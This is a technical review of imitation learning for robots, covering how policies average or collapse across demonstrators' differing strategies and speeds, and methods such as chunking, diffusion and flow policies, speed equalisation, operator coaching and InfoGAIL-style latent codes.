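A robot can take a demonstrated action at every step and still produce a sequence that nobody demonstrated. Suppose that 40% of carriers grip the cup by the rim from above ($x_1$) and set it on the open counter ($y_1$). Another 30% grip it by the handle ($x_2$) and slide it under a low shelf ($y_2$), and the remaining 30% grip it around the body ($x_3$) and also slide it under the shelf.

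The most common grip is $x_1$, at 40%, and the most common way to finish is $y_2$, at 60%. If the robot's camera does not show the grip when the robot finishes, a policy that takes the likeliest action each time will grip the rim and then push its hand into the shelf. Sampling from the probabilities is not safe either, because it produces $x_1$ followed by $y_2$ in $0.4\times0.6=24\%$ of deliveries. Another 24% pair a handle or body grip with $y_1$, so nearly half of deliveries combine a grip and a finish that no one demonstrated together.

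Memory solves the problem if it reaches back far enough. All recordings that began with $x_1$ ended with $y_1$, so a policy that receives its earlier actions as input finishes correctly. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues more generally that a perfect learner with at least as much history as the demonstrator will not cycle between strategies, since such trajectories have zero probability in the data. The problem is harder when the learner has less context than the demonstrator. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) gives subgoals and handedness as examples of influences that persist through a demonstration but do not appear in the state.

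Another solution is to predict a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. If a chunk covers both the grip and the finish, the policy learns the probabilities of whole pairs (40%, 30% and 30%) and doesn't have to match them later. But robots usually carry out only part of a chunk before predicting the next one. *SEAM* (2026) describes how consecutive chunks that start from independent random noise can follow incompatible strategies, such as grasping from above and then from the side. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) calls this "cross-chunk mode stitching" and notes that it can occur even when the policy has kept a diverse set of options. Chunks also don't prevent averaging, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. A policy trained with squared error still predicts the average of the recorded chunks.

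A latent code $z$ that stays fixed for a whole episode can cover a longer stretch:

$$P(x,y)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)$$

If $z$ has one value for each of the three ways of delivering the cup, the robot draws $z$ once and makes every later choice consistent with it. InfoGAIL is designed to learn such codes without labels. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) uses a simpler method that clusters the demonstrated paths and trains a network to recognise the states where they split. At the first such state, if the choice is genuinely open, the robot draws one cluster and keeps to it until the end of the task.

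Yang tested this in a simulated kitchen, where people had completed subtasks such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle in 35 different orders. The robot finished all four of its subtasks in 45.2% of episodes. The best competing method, the Behavior Transformer, which picks a cluster of actions afresh at every step, did so in 29.3%. However, Yang was testing the fifth version of the method, and each of the previous four had done worse than the Behavior Transformer on at least one test task.

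The popularity of chunks is also only weak evidence that real robots suffer from blends across time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compared chunks with policies that predict a single action from a delayed observation. The single-action policies have no mechanism for keeping successive actions consistent, yet they succeeded at least as often as chunks on a standard set of simulated tasks.

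### Policies that can represent several strategies

To avoid the average, a policy has to be able to give high probability to separate actions and low probability to what lies between them. A mixture-density policy does this with several bell curves, each with a weight, a centre and a width that depend on the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\mu_k(s),\sigma_k^2(s)\big)$$

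With $K=2$, the cup example needs one narrow curve at −1 and another at +1. The developer has to choose $K$ in advance.

A discretised policy divides the range of each action into bins and predicts a probability for each bin. It can represent both left and right, but it creates another kind of blend if it predicts each dimension separately. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulated claw machine that picks a point in a picture of toys. If one toy is at the top left and another at the bottom right, choosing the horizontal and vertical positions independently sends the claw to an empty corner half the time. The Behavior Transformer avoids such combinations by clustering whole actions. It then adds a learned correction to the centre of the chosen cluster, but this correction is still an average over the actions in that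 cluster.

Flow policies turn random noise into an action by moving it in small steps. During training, the computer draws a noise value $z$, takes a recorded action $a$, and picks a point $I_t=ta+(1-t)z$ on the line between them. The network sees this point and learns to predict the velocity $a-z$ with squared error. It is still learning an average, but only over the recorded actions that could lie at the end of a line through that point. If half the carriers steer at −1 and half at +1, and $z$ comes from a standard bell curve, this average is

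$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid I_t=x]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

At $t=0$ the expected action is 0, so the first step heads for the stool. At $t=0.5$, a point at $x=0.2$ leads to an expected action of 0.38, and at $t=0.9$ the same point leads almost exactly to +1. As the noise shrinks, it becomes clearer which side the current point belongs to. With a perfect network, half of the starting values end at each side. Diffusion policies work similarly. They learn to predict noise added to recorded actions, then generate an action by removing noise in many steps.

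In the claw machine experiment, only the diffusion policy accurately reproduced the full distribution of recorded actions. But Pearce and colleagues used only seven pictures, so each one appeared with many different actions, which rarely happens with images from robot cameras.

These methods also have a geometric limit. If the final action changes continuously with the starting noise and can reach both −1 and +1, some noise values must lead to the stool. Mazza and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that reaches many separate modes must either switch very sharply between them or put some probability on the actions in between. In the cup example, if steering can change by at most four units per unit of noise, a blocked range one unit wide corresponds to an interval of noise at least a quarter of a unit wide. An interval of that minimum width, centred on zero, contains about 10% of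 draws. A network with a steeper transition sends fewer draws into the blocked range.

### Proposing several actions and choosing one

Diffusion and flow are slow because they generate actions in repeated steps. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a network that proposes $K$ candidate chunks at once and scores each one. Training on a recorded action adjusts only the candidate closest to it. If two candidates start at −0.2 and +0.3, recordings at −1 pull the first toward −1 and recordings at +1 pull the second toward +1, until each matches a demonstrated route. The network learns to score each candidate by predicting its squared error, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted error.

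Like ordinary squared-error training, that score can favour a midpoint between two routes. If people split evenly between −1 and +1, a candidate at either position has an expected error of 2, while a leftover candidate at 0 would have an expected error of 1 and be selected. This training rule would not move the leftover candidate, because it would never be the closest to any recording. If people divide 70/30 and every candidate sits on a real route, the score favours the majority's route.

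In the main test, Qi and colleagues used 100 demonstrations to train a humanoid robot to pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher rack. They ran ten trials per method. With the robot's head following the active hand, the choice policy inserted the plate seven times. Plain behaviour cloning and a diffusion policy each did so five times, but a difference of two successes in ten trials could easily be luck.

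Qi and colleagues also tried averaging the five candidates, but the robot never got the plate into the rack. They infer that the demonstrations contained several strategies that cannot be averaged. But their analysis also shows that the candidates specialised in phases of the task, with one dominating during grasping and another during reaching and handover. A candidate specialised in grasping may make useless predictions during insertion, so averaging could fail even if every demonstrator had used the same strategy.

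### Whether several modes explain the success

Diffusion and flow policies became popular partly because they can represent several strategies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ability explains their results by comparing flow policies with squared-error regression on 28 common benchmarks. It used the same network designs for both, whereas earlier comparisons had often given the newer methods better networks. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

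They then replaced the flow policy's random choice with the average of 64 draws. Averaging a mix of left and right routes would have sent the robot into the obstacle, but success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, from 99% to 97% in the simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task.

In another test, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the data. They recorded a trained flow policy acting with its noise fixed at zero, so that it always gave the same action for the same observation, and trained new policies on those recordings. Flow still did better than regression, with 72% success against 64%, but the gap was 8 points, down from 20 with the human data (78% against 58%). Human variation may therefore explain part of the original gap. The new recordings may also have been easier to copy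 for other reasons, since they came from a network rather than people.

The strongest evidence comes from a policy that cannot represent two strategies. It predicts an action, then refines it in a second step. In training, the second step starts from the recorded action with a little noise added, and both steps learn with squared error. In use, the policy adds no noise, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. The policy roughly matched flow across the benchmarks, and it averaged 46% success to flow's 40% on a version of the two-arm Transport task recorded by several people. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of both methods to combining repeated refinement with noise during training, which kept actions plausible after the robot had drifted into unfamiliar states. They could not explain why the combination has this effect.

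None of this contradicts the derivation of the average. To find out when averaging fails, Yang built a simple task in which demonstrations passed an obstacle in one or more ways. When there were two ways, five methods that sample an action succeeded 72 percentage points more often than a policy trained on absolute error. That advantage disappeared when the average path also reached the goal. It also shrank to 13 points when a tiny shift in the starting position indicated which way to go, and disappeared when the shift was slightly larger.

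How often the robot makes a new prediction can matter as much. On another obstacle task, Yang found that a squared-error policy went from never succeeding to always succeeding when it made a new prediction every two steps instead of every ten. This is probably because, once the robot drifts slightly to one side, the nearby recordings come mostly from people who passed on that side.

Standard benchmarks seem to provide such hints or to contain little real disagreement. Mazza and colleagues searched several of them and found few states with more than one distinct recorded action. Yang used measured disagreement to predict where sampling would help, but the predictions were wrong on all six datasets from the robot-learning collection by Mandlekar and colleagues.

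Pan and colleagues suggest that the data are too sparse for conflicts to appear. Two people may choose opposite routes, but the camera images at that moment are never identical, so a network can learn to steer left for one image and right for the other without averaging the two routes. In the simulated kitchen, small differences in what the robot observed were enough for regression to complete the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow did.

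### Balanced data and one surviving strategy

Sparse data cannot be the full explanation. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) balanced the two turning directions in Push-T as evenly as they could. They started the block 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image. They then trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seeds.

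On average, 97.6% of a policy's attempts turned the block in a single direction. Eight of the ten policies never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied between seeds, so the task did not favour either direction. The policies still performed the task well, covering 95.2% of the target area on average.

To check whether diffusion itself was at fault, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal noise-removal steps directly from demonstrated chunks for the same observation. Starting from 256 noise samples, this calculation produced both directions about equally often and came close to 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained networks came close to only 2.6 on average. The data therefore contained both directions, but the networks failed to reproduce them.

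The proposed explanation is that ordinary training pairs each action with fresh random noise. Clockwise and anticlockwise chunks look alike once they are noisy, so at first the best prediction is their average. The network then has to separate the two directions as the noise shrinks, as in the steering formula. At this stage the trained networks responded far too weakly, only 5.6% as strongly as in the ideal calculation. Small accidents of training could then send every attempt in the same direction.

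The remedy changes only how noise samples are paired with actions. After an initial period of ordinary training, an algorithm matches the noise samples in each batch to the nearest actions, so that different regions of noise come to represent different strategies. The less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of attempts on Push-T, with no loss of performance. Performance fell on other tasks. On a task that involved rotating an object to show its QR code, the method recovered a strategy that had vanished, but that strategy worked only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%.

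But random pairing alone cannot cause the collapse. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary diffusion policy on an artificial task with four equally good answers. They kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and varied the number of answers recorded for each observation. With one answer per observation, the policy memorised it and showed no variety. With 100 answers for each of ten observations, it reproduced all four modes evenly. When the dataset grew to 100,000 examples, one answer per observation was also enough, because the network had learned from neighbouring observations. Ordinary diffusion also kept both modes in the claw machine. The pairing problem may depend on how close together the strategies are or how long the network trains. Neither study varied both the pairing and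 the number of answers per observation.

### When the lost strategies matter

A policy that has collapsed onto one complete route can score very well. It also passes the mean-action test, because the average of many similar clockwise pushes is another clockwise push. The test by Pan and colleagues therefore shows that the trained policies had one mode per observation, but not that the demonstrators agreed. If the aim is only to deliver the coffee, losing the right-hand route does no harm as long as the left one stays open.

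Policies that give one fixed answer are at a disadvantage when circumstances change. When Yang blocked the chosen route with a wall that was absent from the demonstrations, these policies never reached the goal, while policies that sample succeeded in 33% to 48% of episodes. The sampling policy that commits to one route did no better than the others, because it cannot change course once committed.

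Variety also matters for a robot that generates several plans and uses a simulator to pick the best. At randomly chosen moments in a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues recorded ten possible continuations from the same state. This made the plans more varied and improved the results of the search. Their demonstrator was a planning program, and the extra queries took about 30 times as much computation. A simulator could also put several human demonstrators in exactly the same starting state, so that their disagreement would be visible in the data.

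For a simulated population, the collapse is clearly a failure. If half of the real carriers pass on each side but 97.6% of the simulated ones pass on the left, the simulated crowd doesn't match the real one, even if each person in it walks smoothly.

Settling on one strategy can also bring back a habit that pooling would have removed. Suppose half of the carriers pass on the left, including the 30% of all carriers who tap the cup. A majority vote over all carriers leaves out the tap. But among those who pass on the left, 60% tap, so a robot that commits to the left route and then takes the most likely action at the counter will tap every time.

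## Removing differences in speed and technique before training

A policy cannot blend two ways of doing a task if its data contain only one. Some researchers therefore edit the recordings, or coach the people who make them, to remove differences before training. Differences in speed are fairly easy to remove this way, but technique is harder because somebody has to decide which one to keep.

### Bringing demonstrations to a common speed

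Many robot policies predict action chunks with a fixed number of steps, so people who move at different speeds produce different training targets. Suppose two people carry a cup along the same line, one moving 2 cm per step and the other 3 cm. A 12-step chunk covers 24 cm for the first person and 36 cm for the second, so the network gets two different targets for the same image.

Cutting out pauses does not eliminate differences in speed between operators. On the square-nut task, *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* found that recordings by two inexperienced operators lasted 1.93 times as long as those by two experienced ones. Removing nearly motionless steps from both groups' recordings lowered the ratio only to 1.81.

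Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, reject two simple ways of removing speed differences. Using one speed for every movement would spoil tasks such as inserting a plug, where the final alignment has to be slow. Rescaling every recording to the same duration would not correct for people who are fast in one part of the task and slow in another. It would also distort recordings that are long only because the object started further away.

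Their alternative is an action rate model, which predicts the usual speed for each situation. They define the action rate of a chunk of $T$ steps as its total movement:

$$v(a_{t:t+T})=\big\|a^{\text{eef}}_{t:t+T}\big\|_1$$

This is the sum of the absolute displacements of the robot's hand, after scaling each dimension to lie between −1 and 1. The model sees only the observation $o_t$ and learns to predict this number with squared error:

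$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\text{ARM}(o_t)-v(a_{t:t+T})\big)^2\Big]$$

Training with squared error makes the model predict the average speed of everyone recorded in similar situations. The researchers freeze the part of the model that processes images, because otherwise the model could memorise individual recordings and return each person's own speed.

For every training example, they then look for the segment length $L$ whose total movement comes closest to the prediction:

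$$L^*=\arg\min_{0.5T\le L\le1.5T}\big|\text{ARM}(o_t)-v(a_{t:t+L})\big|$$

Finally, they interpolate the $L^*$ recorded actions into exactly $T$ actions, which the policy trains on. If the two cup carriers are equally common, the predicted movement is 30 cm. The slower carrier needs 15 steps to cover it and the faster one needs 10. Interpolation turns both segments into 12 steps of 2.5 cm, so they no longer conflict.

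The limits on $L$ guard against bad predictions but also leave some differences in place. With speeds of 1 and 3 cm per step, the target would be 24 cm, but the slower carrier's chunk would be capped at 18 steps and cover at most 18 cm. Someone who stands still for more than 18 steps contributes a motionless chunk whatever its length. Shi and colleagues list meaningless pauses among the problems their method does not solve.

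Averaging speeds is less dangerous than averaging steering, because the average of two speeds along a path is still a speed along that path. The action rate ignores direction, so steering at −1 and steering at +1 count as the same amount of movement. Both routes stay in the data, as the researchers intended.

They exclude dynamic tasks such as ping-pong, where speed is part of the skill. Speed could also matter in slower tasks. Suppose people walk slowly with full cups of coffee and quickly with half-full ones, and the camera doesn't show how full the cups are. The average speed would then be too fast for a full cup. The method also needs a robot controller precise enough to follow the altered motion.

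### What equalising speed achieved

Shi and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with GO-1, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They pretrained it on data from AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings, and then fine-tuned it on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Each task had 30 trials. Evaluators who did not know which policy was running scored each step of a task 0, 0.5 or 1.

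| Speed equalised during | Average score with a tenth of the pretraining data | Average score with all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Pretraining only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Both stages | 0.53 | 0.64 |

With the smaller pretraining set, pouring improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. In separate tests, equalising speed only during fine-tuning helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 15 demonstrations, it raised the score from 0.35 to 0.52 for the sandwich and from 0.38 to 0.53 for the table. On both tasks, 60 equalised demonstrations did better than 120 ordinary ones.

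The gain with plentiful data is less certain. Shi and colleagues report an increase from 0.83 to 0.93 for wiping the table, but elsewhere they give 0.85 for what appears to be the same equalised condition. The method never uses the operator's identity, so it removes one person's day-to-day variation along with differences between people, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

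### Coaching people towards one technique

Rescaling time cannot turn a sideways tilt of a pan into a forward one. Gandhi and colleagues therefore intervene while people are still recording. They first train five networks on demonstrations from one proficient operator. Together these networks form the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and each action $a$ that a newcomer takes in state $s$ gets a compatibility score:

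$$\mathcal{M}(s,a)=\begin{cases}1-\min\!\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right)&\text{if novelty}(s)<\eta\\[2mm]1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Novelty is the standard deviation of the five networks' predictions. When the networks agree, the state is familiar and the newcomer should act much as the first operator did. Every action scores 1 in states where they disagree, because the base policy needs data there. On the square-nut task, $\lambda$ was 0.4, so in a familiar state a squared difference of 0.1 scored 0.75 and a difference of 0.4 or more scored 0.

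Filtering finished recordings by the score had mixed results. The base policy for the square nut succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding the least compatible operator's recordings lowered this to 27.3%, and filtering them brought it back to 37.3%. For putting a hammer in a drawer, adding five recordings from one operator cut success from 24.7% to 4.0%, and filtering made no difference.

Compatibility also depends on the learner. Adding another operator's five hammer recordings lowered the five-network policy's score from 24.7% to 8.0%. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, scored 43.3% without them and 48.0% with them. That increase is well within the variation between training runs, but there was no sign of a similar drop.

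In the coached condition, newcomers first watched five runs in the base operator's style. While they recorded, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The system rejected an attempt if the number of actions scoring 0 exceeded 5% of the length of an accepted demonstration. It then replayed the attempt's three worst stretches beside a similar demonstration from the base operator.

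| Task | Base policy | With uncoached data | With uncoached data, filtered | With coached data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | not reported | 85% |

Filtering the uncoached data barely helped, which suggests that coaching changed how people moved rather than just selecting their better attempts. However, all four participants in each of the hammer and egg studies recorded without coaching first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The round-nut study randomly assigned 16 people to the two conditions, but its 6.1-point gain was about as large as the variation between people.

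These results are from 2022 and come from small networks trained with squared error, which makes the networks especially prone to blending different techniques. In the egg task, some uncoached people tilted the pan sideways, while the base operator tilted it forward. One policy trained on both moved sideways and forward, then failed.

Later work has tried other ways to get consistent data. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, found that physically guiding the arm produced cleaner data than remote control. They recommend adding a few guided demonstrations to a set collected by remote control. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) studies the operator's display, because people may rely on cues that the policy's sensors never receive. It tests whether novices become more consistent when they see a robot hand only as points at its fingertips and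 joints.

The easiest option is to give demonstrators instructions. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,362 hours of head-camera video. In the part that companies recorded, demonstrators had to use one strategy for each subtask and avoid hesitating or correcting themselves. In the part that universities recorded, people followed identical instructions and tutorial videos but still differed in timing, coordination and hand paths.

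### More people, same amount of data

A team with a fixed recording budget would do best to hire one person if differences between people only did harm. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, policies for the square nut task did better when trained on 40 demonstrations from one experienced operator than on 20 from each of two, with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

Mixing experienced and inexperienced operators carried a further penalty. A dataset from the inexperienced pair had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the experienced pair to give the same success within 25 seconds. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a half-and-half dataset would have to be

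$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1.55}\approx1.22$$

times as large. It actually had to be 1.37 times as large, about 13% more than predicted. When the robot had 100 seconds, the gap between the two pairs nearly closed, but the penalty for mixing stayed the same. With 100 demonstrations, the mixed data then gave 47% success, while the inexperienced pair's data alone gave 52%. Replacing half of the weaker recordings with better ones had made the robot worse.

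This fits the argument by Shi and colleagues that conflicting speeds confuse a policy, though the study did not test this by equalising the speeds. The results also depended on which people were paired. Of the four pairings of one experienced and one inexperienced operator, one needed about 30% more demonstrations than predicted and another about 15% fewer. Mismatched recordings that a team already has are still worth keeping, because adding 40 inexperienced demonstrations to 40 experienced ones helped about as much as adding 18 more experienced ones would have.

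Punamiya and colleagues used a different measure and found that adding people had the opposite effect. They kept the data at two hours of clothes-folding in one scene and raised the number of camera wearers from 1 to 16. Adding wearers lowered the error in predicting the hand movements of someone absent from the training data. Error also fell when they raised the number of wearers from 4 to 12 while keeping the data at eight hours across eight scenes.

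That comparison did not involve a robot, so it provides little evidence about task success. A model that predicts a new person's actions benefits from training on someone similar, but a robot can fold a shirt well in one person's style. According to *HubEgo-100K*, nobody has yet varied the number of people while keeping the total hours fixed when pretraining on head-camera video. *HubEgo-100K* also cites an earlier project, BC-Z, in which pooling data from several robots and operators made a single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame the problem.

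### The cost of standardising people

Very uniform data can leave a robot helpless when it drifts off the usual path. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied the shape of demonstrated paths while holding the number of demonstrations fixed. They aligned the paths, removed differences in speed and size, and scored their variety as

$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

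where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th independent direction in which the paths differ, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of such directions.

In simulation, a planning program sent the arm through a random point on a circle above its target, and a wider circle gave more varied paths. Policies trained from scratch often improved with a little variety and got worse with a lot. The best amount of variety fell as the number of demonstrations grew, and a large pretrained model did best with the most uniform data. On a real arm, three people gave 100 demonstrations at each level of variety. Stacking a cube worked best with moderate variety, while performance at opening a drawer and putting a toy in a basket fell as variety increased. Standardising demonstrations therefore seems to do the least harm when the learner already does the task well.

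Success rates on the usual task can hide the loss of a valid minority strategy. Suppose the base operator always passes the stool on the left, steering at −1. A newcomer who steers at +1 in front of the stool differs by 2, which gives a squared difference of 4, ten times the threshold of 0.4. If a demonstration lasts 200 steps, 11 such steps are enough to reject it. The score depends on how closely the newcomer matches the base operator, not on whether the cup arrived.

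Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this limit with an example. If the base operator pours the cereal before the milk, their system will steer everyone towards pouring the cereal first, whatever they prefer. They confine the method to tasks where such choices do not matter. The base operator's technique may not be the most common one, since it becomes the standard by being recorded first.

Coaching can spread habits in the same way. If the base operator taps the cup on the counter, a newcomer who sets it down without tapping may see a red light. Once everyone has learned to tap, pooling their demonstrations cannot remove the habit. Recording a few people before coaching anyone would at least show which parts of the base operator's technique others leave out.

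## Style codes discovered without labels

Coaching everyone towards one technique removes variation that a robot may need later. Another approach keeps the recordings as they are and gives the policy an extra input, a latent code, that selects one way of acting. The recordings have no style labels, so training has to determine which style each value of the code selects.

### How InfoGAIL works

InfoGAIL adds such a code to GAIL's contest between policy and classifier. Li and colleagues assume that every demonstration starts with a hidden draw. A code $c$ comes from a known distribution $p(c)$ and picks one policy out of a mixture, and the demonstrator follows that policy to the end. The learner has a policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$, the classifier $D(s,a)$, and a third network, $Q$, that guesses the code from the behaviour. Training repeats four steps:

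1. Draw several codes from $p(c)$ and run the policy with each one, holding the code fixed for the whole run.
2. Train $D$ to tell these runs from the demonstrations.
3. Train $Q$ to recover the code from the runs. The algorithm drew the codes itself, so the right answers are available.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding pairs that $D$ takes for demonstrated ones and pairs from which $Q$ recovers the code.

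If $V(\pi,D)$ stands for GAIL's objective without its randomness term, the full objective is

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;V(\pi,D)-\lambda_1L_I(\pi,Q)-\lambda_2H(\pi)$$

$V$ pushes the policy's behaviour, combined across all codes, towards the demonstrators' behaviour. $L_I$ grows as the code becomes easier to recover, and $H(\pi)$ rewards randomness in the policy, as it does in plain GAIL.

$L_I$ stands in for the mutual information between the code and the trajectory $\tau$, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about its code:

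$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)-H(c\mid\tau)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c\mid\tau)\big]$$

The true probability $P(c\mid\tau)$ is hard to compute, so $Q$ replaces it, at a cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c\mid\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid\tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid\tau)\big)\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

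$$I(c;\tau)\ge\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)=L_I$$

This technique, variational information maximisation, is older than both InfoGAIL and *InfoGAN* (2016), which applied it to generative networks. The bound is exact when $Q$ matches the true probabilities. For a discrete code, the bound's maximum is $H(c)$, which it reaches when the code can be identified with certainty from every trajectory. With two equally likely codes, this maximum is $\ln2\approx0.69$.

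In practice, $Q$ processes one state-action pair at a time, because whole trajectories of camera images would take too much computation. This shortcut affects what the code represents.

### Why plain GAIL can ignore the code

Suppose half of the coffee carriers pass the stool on the left and half on the right, and the code has two equally likely values. One policy passes on the left under the first value and on the right under the second. Another ignores the code and picks a side at random. Both pass on each side half the time, so $D$ cannot distinguish them, because the code is not one of its inputs. Only $L_I$ differs between them. It is $\ln2\approx0.69$ for the first policy, where $Q$ can recover the code from the side taken, and $\ln2+\ln\tfrac12=0$ for the second, where $Q$ can do no better than give each value probability $\tfrac12$.

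The randomness bonus has the opposite effect. If passing the stool is the only decision, the policy that picks at random has $\ln2$ more entropy than the one that uses the code, so $\lambda_1$ must exceed $\lambda_2$ for InfoGAIL to favour using the code. Plain GAIL has no $L_I$ term, and the bonus favours ignoring the code.

### Three circles and two manoeuvres

In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, a point moves across a plane at constant speed, and the policy chooses its direction from its last five positions. The unlabelled demonstrations follow three different circles. InfoGAIL used a code with three possible values and reproduced a different circle for each value. Plain GAIL, which received the same kind of code without the $L_I$ term, drew circular paths but did not separate the three circles, much as the argument above predicts. Behaviour cloning drifted away from the circles.

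The main experiments used a car-racing simulator, where the policy received camera images, the car's speed and damage, and the policy's last two actions. In one set of demonstrations, the driver took a turn in either the inside or the outside lane. In the other, the driver overtook a car on the left or the right. Both experiments used 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each and a two-valued code with equal probabilities.

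By the end of training, each value produced a distinct manoeuvre, with few exceptions. Li and colleagues then ran $Q$ on the human recordings. For overtaking, it assigned 81.9% of state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for k-means clustering and 85.8% and 90.8% for two supervised classifiers. For turning, $Q$ assigned nearly all pairs correctly.

Plain GAIL blended passing on the left with passing on the right. Its car passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Because $D$ scores each pair separately, the policy could match many of the leftward pairs without ever completing a pass on the left.

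The same work reports that a trained car drove slightly further than the human expert, averaging 1,227 against 1,204. The car's runs used no style code and included a reward for speed, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of codes.

Li and colleagues compared the codes only with manoeuvres, not with drivers, although they present the method as a way to separate individuals who do the same task differently. One driver may overtake on the left in one recording and on the right in the next, so a code that identifies the side does not necessarily identify the driver.

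### Continuing someone else's driving

Traffic simulators often start from a real recording and then let a policy take over one car. InfoGAIL would draw a code at random at that point, so a cautious driver could suddenly become aggressive. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, introduce Burn-InfoGAIL, which instead runs $Q$ on every step of the recorded stretch and uses the code it predicts most often. The policy then drives with this code, and $Q$ has to recover it from the new driving.

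$Q$ now supplies the code that it later has to recover, so it can score perfectly by giving every driver the same code. It did this when trained without a safeguard, recovering its codes perfectly even though they had no relation to the true driving styles. The remedy is an extra reward for spreading the recordings evenly over the codes, which assumes that all styles are equally common.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested Burn-InfoGAIL on a simulated oval track with four classes of driver (aggressive, passive, speeder and tailgater). They measured agreement between the codes and the classes with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, and doesn't depend on how the groups are named. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16. A supervised classifier scored 0.95, so the recordings contained almost all the information needed to tell the classes apart,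 but the codes missed much of it.

The driving improved more clearly. Over 30 seconds, Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the original car's speed and position. But the four "styles" were settings of a rule-based controller, so this experiment did not match codes to people either.

### Encoding a whole demonstration

A variational autoencoder finds codes without a classifier or a simulator. An encoder network reads a recorded trajectory and outputs a distribution $q(z\mid\tau)$ over codes, and a policy has to predict the recorded actions from the state and a code drawn from that distribution. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, derive the objective from ordinary behaviour cloning. They write the probability of an action as an average over codes, multiply and divide by $q$, and apply Jensen's inequality, which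 says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result for a trajectory of $T$ steps is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\log p(a_t\mid s_t)\ge\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term on the right improves when the code helps to predict the actions. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior $p(z)$, which it must do to store anything about the trajectory. Morton and Kochenderfer had to keep the weight on this penalty at 0.05 or below, because at higher weights training favoured matching the prior over improving the policy.

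They used the same four controller classes on the same kind of track. Their encoder placed the classes in largely separate regions of a two-dimensional code space, with the clearest gap between fast and slow drivers. Moving the code along one dimension changed the simulated car's final speed from about 10 to about 30 metres per second.

That clean separation came from test traffic in which every car belonged to the same class. Morton and Kochenderfer did this to avoid cases such as an aggressive driver stuck behind a passive one. In mixed traffic, a car's speed also depends on the car in front. Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested an encoder of this type in traffic where aggressive cars bunched up behind passive ones. When they clustered its codes, the clusters' agreement with the classes was only 0.24.

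Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) combined such an encoder with GAIL in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*. They first trained the encoder, then gave its code to both the policy and the classifier, so that the policy had to imitate a particular demonstration instead of the whole collection. If the code removes most of the ambiguity, the behavior to imitate for each code has about one mode, so GAIL has few distinct behaviors to blend or drop. On a simulated two-legged walker, plain GAIL blended different gaits, while the combined method reproduced many of them and matched their speeds more closely than the encoder's own policy did.

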